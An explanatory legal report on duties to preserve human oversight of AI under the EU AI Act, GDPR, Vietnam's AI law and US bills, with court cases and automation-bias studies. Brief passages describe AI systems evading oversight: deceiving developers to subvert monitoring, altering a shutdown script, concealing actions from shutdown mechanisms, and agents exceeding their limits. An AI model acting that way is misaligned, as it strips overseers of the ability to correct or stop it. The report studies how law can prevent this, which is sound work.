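# Legal duties to preserve human oversight of AI systems, and the separate prohibition on obstructing it

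## What are the legal duties of human oversight, and whom do they bind?

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people monitor the system and correct, override or stop it. Overriding means disregarding, changing or reversing the system's output. Many AI laws and bills now require such arrangements, usually by giving companies duties such as building a stop control, keeping a log or putting a trained person in charge. A few rules also forbid interfering with oversight. The clearest is in Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, which prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms people use to oversee AI systems.

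An oversight mechanism is any tool, record, role or procedure used for oversight, such as a stop control, a log or a reviewer's power to reverse a decision. The breadth of the term matters because editing the log can defeat a reviewer as surely as disabling the stop control.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was the first major AI statute. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's provision on human oversight, states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provision covers only "high-risk" systems, which include some used for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.

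People often cause confusion by using "human in the loop" as another name for human oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the ideas by whether the system can produce a result without the person. She is in the loop if it cannot, and "on the loop" if it can but she is able to redirect or halt it. In their example, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car makes only after she confirms them, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless she steps in.

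Baum and Laux treat human oversight in the legal sense as a demanding version of the switch. The overseer must be prepared to intervene and able to do so effectively. Being in the loop is not enough, since a clerk who must click "approve" on every file is in the loop even if she reads none of them. EU law has both models. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch. They note that many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", to require a gate.

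### Who oversees whom

Legal texts use "oversight" for at least three relations, often without marking the change.

Article 14 regulates an operator's oversight of a system in use, such as a loan officer's ability to reject a credit model's score. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is running.

A developer oversees its own models, including those it runs only inside the company. This kind of oversight is prominent in American proposals about the most capable models. For example, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts it as a "critical safety incident" when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

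A public authority oversees a company by asking for documents, inspecting premises and issuing orders, and its officials may never touch the AI system. Vietnam's law requires companies under inspection to hand over technical dossiers, system logs and training data, according to the English text in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by VGP, the government's news portal. State agencies can also require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

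The FRONTIER Act uses "oversight" in two senses. Its long title refers to "Federal oversight" of the development and deployment of frontier AI, which means officials supervising companies. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes certain crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", where oversight means people supervising the model.

The relations also depend on one another. An inspector relies on logs that the developer or operator has kept, and an order to suspend a model achieves little if the company has no working way to stop it. But one relation can work while another fails. For example, a company can answer every letter from its regulator even though its operators' stop button does not work.

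### Four kinds of rule

The rules themselves differ in what they demand:

- A duty to build or keep a capability. The AI Act requires that an overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure.
- A duty to staff the capability and use it. Under the same Act, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in policing and border control.
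- A ban on interfering with the capability. Vietnam's law prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying mechanisms for human oversight, intervention and control.
- A power to order its use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after certain serious incidents.

A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. If its stop control works but nobody on the night shift has the authority to use it, the company has met the duty to build the capability but not the duty to staff it.

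Vietnam's law is unusual in containing all four kinds of provision. In VGP's translation, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and intervene, deployers must monitor those systems and preserve the ability to intervene during use, Article 7 bans obstructing human oversight, and state agencies can require suspension. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such ban. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer because it mentions sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, but it treats the sabotage as an incident the company must report, not as an offence in itself.

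An example from outside AI helps show the difference between a ban on interference and an ordinary safety rule. A bakery's dough mixer might have a hinged guard over the bowl that cuts the motor when lifted. If the manufacturer instead sold the mixer without a guard, and a baker injured his hand as a result, he would complain that the machine was unsafe. A court would probably weigh the cost of a guard against the likelihood and severity of the injury, and might look at what other manufacturers do.

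Now suppose the mixer came with its guard, but a shift manager taped down the switch so that staff could add flour while the motor ran. The complaint is then that someone disabled the guard. An inspector can establish this from the tape before any accident happens, without deciding how safe dough mixers ought to be.

A general safety duty requires keeping risk acceptably low, usually judged by what is reasonable or proportionate. The FRONTIER Act would have independent assessors judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would put a "duty of care" on AI firms. Both standards call for a judgement about how much risk is too much. Vietnam's ban is different because it prohibits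 obstructing human oversight.

### Who carries the duties

EU law divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who reviews the scores is the human overseer, but the two companies must by law make her review possible.

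Vietnam's law uses nearly the same terms, but it also defines a "developer" as whoever designs, builds, trains or fine-tunes a system and directly controls the technical work. A firm that sells someone else's system under its own brand is therefore a provider but not a developer. Using a system for personal, non-commercial purposes does not make someone a deployer, and the law does not cover AI activities solely for national defence, security and cipher work.

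American proposals focus instead on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Further duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest duties apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

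The AI Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds in dollars. It would cover a company that operates a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that trained an enormous model but sold very little access to it could be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act and still fall outside the Kill Switch Act.

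These differences determine who has any duty at all. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope, and observed that such disagreements have held up legislation before.

### Who can obstruct, and who can answer for it

Obstruction is conduct that blocks, disables, weakens or falsifies an oversight mechanism. A company can obstruct oversight, for example by shipping an update that, without notice, stops recording the errors its customers' reviewers rely on. An employee can do it against the company's wishes, perhaps by muting alerts to meet a quota. An outsider can do it by breaking in and taking over the control channel. An AI system can do it if, while pursuing a task, it alters the script that would have shut it down.

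The law can punish only persons, which in law include companies and other organisations as well as human beings. An AI system has no money to pay a fine and cannot legally be a defendant, so Vietnam's sanctions apply to "organizations and individuals". If an outsider unlawfully interferes with a system, the outsider must pay for the damage, and the provider or deployer shares the liability if it was at fault for letting the interference happen.

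When an AI system itself obstructs oversight, lawmakers have to make someone else answer for it. The AI Kill Switch Act lists as an incident any case in which an AI system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The resulting duties all fall on the company, which must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it and carry out any order the Secretary then issues. Whether the company has itself done anything wrong depends on what the law required it to do beforehand.

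### Laws, bills and drafts

Some of these instruments bind companies today, but others have no binding force. A law is in force once it has been enacted and its starting date has arrived, though some of its duties may begin later. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted its AI law on 10 December 2025 and the law took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already operating on that date have twelve more months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. The AI Act also sets separate starting dates for its duties on high-risk systems.

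Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A U.S. federal bill becomes law only when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto.

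Neither is close to certain. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though sponsors can reintroduce it.

A discussion draft is even more tentative, because its sponsors circulate it for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with state law.

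Several states have legislated before Congress. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. These disclosure duties help a public authority oversee a company, but they do not themselves guarantee anyone a means of stopping an AI system. Federal legislation could remove some of the state duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the draft's preemption language, which makes federal law displace state law, could reach three state laws on frontier developers. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws.

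| Instrument | Kind of rule | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duty to build a capability; duty to staff and use it for remote biometric identification | Law in force; separate starting dates for high-risk duties |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Duty to staff and use: limits on solely automated decisions | Law in force; applies since May 2018 |
| Vietnam's AI law | All four kinds, including a ban on interference | Law in force since 1 March 2026; existing systems have until March or September 2027 |
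| US state laws on frontier models | Mainly duties to publish and report | California's law in force; Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026; federal preemption possible |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Duty to keep a capability; power to order its use | Federal bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Power to order suspension or restriction; duties to report and undergo audits | Federal bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
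| Senate negotiators' draft | General safety duty; power to block unsafe models | Draft, as reported in September 2026 |

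## What must a person be able to do for oversight to count in law?

Courts and regulators have mostly addressed this question in disputes about decisions on individuals, such as refusing someone a loan or closing a driver's account. The main EU rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

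If someone takes a real part in a decision before it is made, the decision is not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, an employee may have to review the result later if the person affected asks. Companies therefore have a reason to involve someone early and give that person as little work as possible, such as confirming a list of results at the end of each day.

### Authority and competence to change the decision

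European regulators responded with a test of what the reviewer can do. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised the test in 2019, when the UK still applied EU law. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it. The test for a review after the decision is much the same. The ICO quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, under which the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

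A person acting alone needs both authority and competence to pass the test, but sometimes one employee has the authority and another has the competence. A junior clerk may understand a credit score perfectly well but need a signature to depart from it, while the manager who can sign may have no idea what went into the score.

The test does not mention time. A reviewer who has authority and competence but must clear 400 files a day will probably follow the recommendation in nearly all of them. A regulator would then have to rely on the rule against routine application.

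### Scores that others rely on: SCHUFA

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

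The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself a decision, provided that the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated because it had never seen the calculation.

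Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore might not take the scoring company outside Article 22. The more closely a bank follows the score, the stronger the case that the scoring company has already made the decision. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. To escape Article 22, a scoring company would presumably need evidence that its customers often lend to people with low scores, or refuse people with high ones, for reasons of their own.

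### Token review: the Uber cases

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's human reviewers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that staff on a specialist risk team had investigated the signals, and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed for good. The Amsterdam district court had accepted this argument in 2021.

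The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. Having two employees sign off did not help Uber if it could not show what they knew and did. The ruling also puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because a driver cannot find out what happened in Uber's offices.

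The largest fine so far in a case under Article 22 also concerned Uber's drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers lost their income through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

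The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association brought a collective complaint for more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices in question but has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. An Uber spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

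That reply might not be enough even if it is true, because the timing of the reviews also matters. If software blocks a driver on Friday and an employee restores the account on Monday, the driver has lost a weekend's earnings to a decision that no human took part in. The employee's review is then a remedy, and Uber would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to justify the block.

### The UK's statutory test

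Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The provision took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm briefing *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

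The same section loosens the rule that the test triggers. The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

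Ministers can also adjust the definition by making regulations that state whether the kinds of case they describe have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Ministers could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping in a particular industry, or to declare that checking a small sample of decisions is enough.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have stepped in but never opened the file would seem to satisfy this wording, though she would fail the general test, which requires involvement. The police are subject to the general test. They may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if they reconsider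 the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the general test requires that someone can affect the outcome in a real way before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. The timing requirement addresses cases like the Friday block. Discretion also adds to authority. A reviewer whose manual lets her correct typing errors but tells her to follow the score in every other case has authority over the file but almost no discretion.

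None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft dated 31 March 2026, and the older version stays available until the ICO finishes the new one. The draft will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In mid-November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the ICO has also asked companies for evidence on AI agents, including how they keep logs and who is legally responsible for the data.

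### The five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from the system, whereas the GDPR starts from the individual decision. Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into a high-risk system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The provider must then supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". In the European Commission's current text they are, in outline:

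- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available.
- (d) Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
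- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

Clause (a) covers faults that no single output reveals. A recruiter who reads applications one at a time might find each ranking plausible and miss that the software has begun to mark down everyone with a career break. She needs figures across many applications to notice the pattern, so a provider that shows her only the current file has not given her the means to monitor the system.

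Clause (b) differs from the others because it describes a state of mind. A provider can train staff and put warnings on the screen, but it cannot make a tired reviewer sceptical, and in experiments people have often followed wrong advice from a machine. The clause seems easier than any of the others to satisfy formally without achieving its purpose.

Clause (d) requires that the overseer be able to leave the system out of a case altogether, as well as to reject its output. A hospital rule requiring doctors to accept the software's triage category for every patient would be hard to reconcile with that. The overseer must also be able to reverse an output, which may mean undoing something that has already taken effect.

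The safe state in clause (e) means that the stopped system does no further harm and the work can continue by other means. If an emergency call centre uses AI to rank incoming calls, switching the ranking off is safe only if the operators have another way to decide whom to answer first. A button that freezes the screen mid-shift would stop the system without meeting the requirement.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14(5) also requires a check by two people. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must verify the match "separately". If one officer confirms a match and a colleague countersigns without looking at the images, only one person has verified it. The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement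 disproportionate.

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". This matters more than any item on the list because it requires the provider to achieve a result. A provider could supply a dashboard, a manual and a stop button and still fall short if a trained user could not detect serious errors with them. Baum and Laux likewise expect the overseer to reduce the AI system's risks substantially. They admit that it is hard to say how much reduction is enough, since there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

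European standards bodies are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, reports that these bodies expected to finish the standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026. It also notes that the accuracy standard describes metrics and methods but sets no threshold for putting a system on the market. If the oversight standard does the same, providers will know how to measure the effectiveness of oversight but will still have to decide for themselves how effective it needs to be.

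### Deployers, logs and dates

Most overseers work for the deployer, and Article 26 governs what the deployer must do for them. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists several further duties. The deployer must:

- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions;
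- monitor the system's operation on the basis of those instructions;
- suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, without undue delay, if it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

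Article 26 does not mention time, but its requirement of "support" could be important, because an employer that gives a trained reviewer ten seconds per case has arguably not supported her.

Logs let someone check later whether oversight took place. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

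Outside biometrics, Article 12 does not expressly require a record of what the human did. A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that this matters because many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and systems, such as confusion about who was responsible for checking. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors. They might show that an AI system recommended refusing a benefit at 10:14 and that the refusal went out at 10:15, but not whether the caseworker opened the file in between. The Amsterdam court faced a similar gap when it asked what Uber's reviewers had contributed. A deployer that wants to prove meaningful review would benefit from recording more than the Act clearly requires.

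None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the delay largely to the late technical standards. The *Article 12* and *Article 26* pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu give the same two dates for the logging duties and the deployers' duties.

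Until December 2027, the GDPR remains the main binding EU rule on human involvement in decisions about individuals. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case report that Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the amendments.

### A reviewer in every decision, or a supervisor outside them

The GDPR and the AI Act can lead to different conclusions about whether human oversight in the same workplace is sufficient. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 applications for small loans a day, and a model recommends whether to approve each one. The bank could require a loan officer to click "confirm" before any decision goes out, with about ten seconds for each file. Or it could send the decisions out automatically while a supervisor watches the refusal rates, reads a sample of files, reverses decisions she finds wrong and suspends the model if something seems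 wrong.

The loan officer is involved in all 2,000 decisions, and under the bare wording of Article 22 her click might be enough to stop them being "solely" automated. It would probably not satisfy the regulators' test or the Amsterdam court's reasoning, because ten seconds leaves her no time to weigh anything up. It would not amount to effective oversight under Article 14 either.

Nearly all the answers take effect without the supervisor's involvement, so they count as solely automated under Article 22, and the bank needs an exception and the safeguards that go with it. But she may still provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run arrangement of this kind can protect people better than involving a human in each decision, which the wording of Article 22 seems to require.

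The contrast fits the text of Article 22 better than it fits the practice of regulators and courts, who already treat authority, competence and real influence as conditions of effective review. The remaining difference is that Article 22 protects the individual, such as an applicant refused a loan, while Article 14 addresses the risks of the system as a whole. A supervisor who halves the model's error rate does a great deal for applicants in general, but a refused applicant whose file she did not sample gets no help from this and still needs a right to have somebody review it.

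| | GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Article 22A | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | A decision about one person | A decision about one person | A high-risk system in use |
| What the human needs | Authority and competence to change the decision (regulators' reading) | Meaningful involvement; in the ICO's reading, real influence before the decision applies | The five abilities, so that oversight is effective |
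| Must a human take part in every decision? | Yes, or Article 22 applies | Yes, or the safeguards apply | No, except to verify remote biometric matches |
| Who must comply | Whoever controls the use of the personal data | Whoever controls the use of the personal data | The provider, with separate duties for deployers |
| Start date | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

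A bank that uses AI to score consumers' creditworthiness will have to satisfy both EU laws from December 2027. To save money, it might make the loan officer the overseer too. The Act doesn't forbid this, but Baum and Laux see a conflict between the officer's job of keeping applications moving and the overseer's job of sometimes stopping them. Working with the system every day may also teach the officer to judge risk the way the system does. They give the example of a clinician whose years of working with automated alerts have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override an alert, but her judgment is less independent of the system than it appears.

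They suggest two ways to limit the problem. The bank could have someone outside the daily work look at patterns across many decisions. It could also build tools that show the officer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Neither removes the conflict, but a separate reviewer could at least notice that the officer agrees with the model 99.8% of the time.

### Do deployers have to carry out the provider's measures?

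Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act leaves a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must design for oversight and may specify measures for the deployer to implement, but in their reading the deployer has only minimal obligations to implement them. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, which they think does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight arrangements. They describe the deployer's monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspension when a risk appears. The deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to appoint competent people. Gardhouse and colleagues find such light duties odd because the deployer is the company closest to what the system does in practice.

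*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reads the same provisions as a division of labour in which the provider is responsible for design and the deployer for organisation. It relies on the duty to assign competent people and the duty to take technical and organisational measures so that the system is used according to its instructions.

The Act's text supports this reading more than Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures. If the instructions require two trained assessors to review every rejection, a deployer with one untrained assessor is not using the system as instructed. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase makes little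 sense unless the deployer is supposed to implement those measures.

The criticism holds where the instructions are vague. A provider that wants to sell software has little reason to deter customers with expensive staffing requirements, and might write only that "appropriate human review is recommended". The deployer could then comply with the instructions while doing very little. The strength of its duty would depend on the provider's drafting, at least until a regulator held that the provider had breached Article 14. No court can settle the point under the Act before the duties start to apply in December 2027.

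### AI agents and anticipatory oversight

A more basic objection concerns AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes an overseer can understand what the system is doing in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible, and that these assumptions often fail for agents. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and may hand work to other agents. Once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file, there may be no safe state to return to.

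They add that the provider of an agent often builds it on another company's general-purpose model. To explain the agent's limits to an overseer, the provider needs detailed information about that model, and they consider the Act's disclosure rules too general to supply it. Close supervision is also expensive, and it undermines the reason for using an agent.

Their point about emergency stops is less convincing. They describe a kill switch as a device that shuts a system down after specified events, and object that nobody can specify those events in advance for an agent in unfamiliar situations. Article 14 requires a button or procedure that a person can use, and she can press the button without having predicted the fault. She must still notice the fault in time, so the problem of visibility remains even if the button works.

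Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and providers must take the system's level of autonomy into account. This flexibility does not fully resolve the difficulty of overseeing autonomous systems, because greater autonomy strengthens the case for careful oversight while making it harder to watch each action. Many agents will also fall outside Article 14 altogether, because the Act does not class an AI system as high-risk merely for being an agent.

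Baum and colleagues accept much of the objection and propose moving part of the human's work earlier, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she could miss that for weeks the agent had been turning down the same student's requests for supervision.

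Under their proposal, she first writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, which also states when the agent must hand a matter back to her. The agenda might forbid sending unpublished results outside the group, give students' requests priority over conference invitations, and require the agent to stop and ask whenever a journalist writes. The agent works within these limits. Afterwards she compares its logs and justifications with the agenda, which she revises for the next round. After finding the declined requests, for instance, she could add that the agent may never refuse a student without asking her.

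The idea builds on older research into automated control, which describes a supervisor's work as planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring suffers most when a machine acts quickly, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They would keep live intervention, using tripwires and uncertainty thresholds to determine when it happens.

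For this to work, the system must let the human express her reasons in a form the agent can use (articulability), check the agent's conduct against those reasons (inspectability) and change them when they prove wrong (modifiability). Baum and colleagues match these properties to Article 14. Inspectability corresponds to understanding and monitoring the system under clause (a), and articulability helps with interpreting its output under clause (c). Modifiability, with containment tools such as tripwires, supports overriding and stopping the system under clauses (d) and (e).

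This match leaves out clause (b), which is significant because a supervisor who reads the agent's justifications for its choices may come to trust them too readily, just as a reviewer may trust a score. The match with clause (a) is also debatable. Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and Baum and colleagues count setting the agenda and the later inspection as part of that period. That is plausible for an agent that runs for months, but less so for one that can do irreversible damage in its first hour.

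The proposal is more useful for deciding who must answer when something goes wrong. The user must answer if the agenda was incomplete or nobody read the logs, and the provider must answer if the agent could not take up the agenda or ignored it. If everyone met their responsibilities and harm still happens, the user still owes the people affected an explanation, though not necessarily an admission of blame. Baum and colleagues mean this as a moral duty and leave compensation to the law.

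Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a company could produce an agenda and an inspection schedule and change nothing. They also limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents, and say that extending it to institutional users would take further work. That is a serious limit for a proposal about Article 14, because most deployers of high-risk systems are companies or public bodies. Baum and colleagues also leave open whether a regulator might treat writing an agenda as a substantial modification of the system, which could give the deployer a provider's duties.

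They think the record of agents already in use suggests that the three properties are mostly absent, and that the best-documented fault is agents failing to stay within their limits. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and the technology cannot yet support it, companies should delay deploying such agents until it can.

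## How well do human overseers do the job the law gives them?

Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR both rely on a competent person noticing when an AI system is wrong and correcting it. In courts, hospitals and experiments, researchers have found that overseers catch some errors but miss many others, and often overrule the system when it is right.

### Override rates in the field

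American judges depart from risk-assessment systems' advice fairly often, which suggests that they don't merely rubber-stamp it. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in deciding whether to release defendants before trial, 70% of the time. It cites other studies that also found frequent overrides.

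Frequent overrides are not necessarily good oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. *Man and machine* cites a study in which only some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information the algorithm lacked. It is also hard to tell from court records whether a particular override was right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

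Police officers in London made the opposite mistake and trusted live facial recognition too much. Green cites research finding that they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and can control when the system gets it wrong. A 2023 experiment asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EDPS, the regulator that supervises how EU institutions use personal data. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in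 medical diagnosis. The study was small and took place outside routine care, and Sánchez treats findings from simulated readings as hypotheses that need further testing.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing the AI system's. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched sides to agree with the system 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

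The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among its wrong answers must have been higher. Time pressure did not make the experts wrongly defer to the system more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers had to filter out so much data that they could report only descriptive statistics on automation bias.

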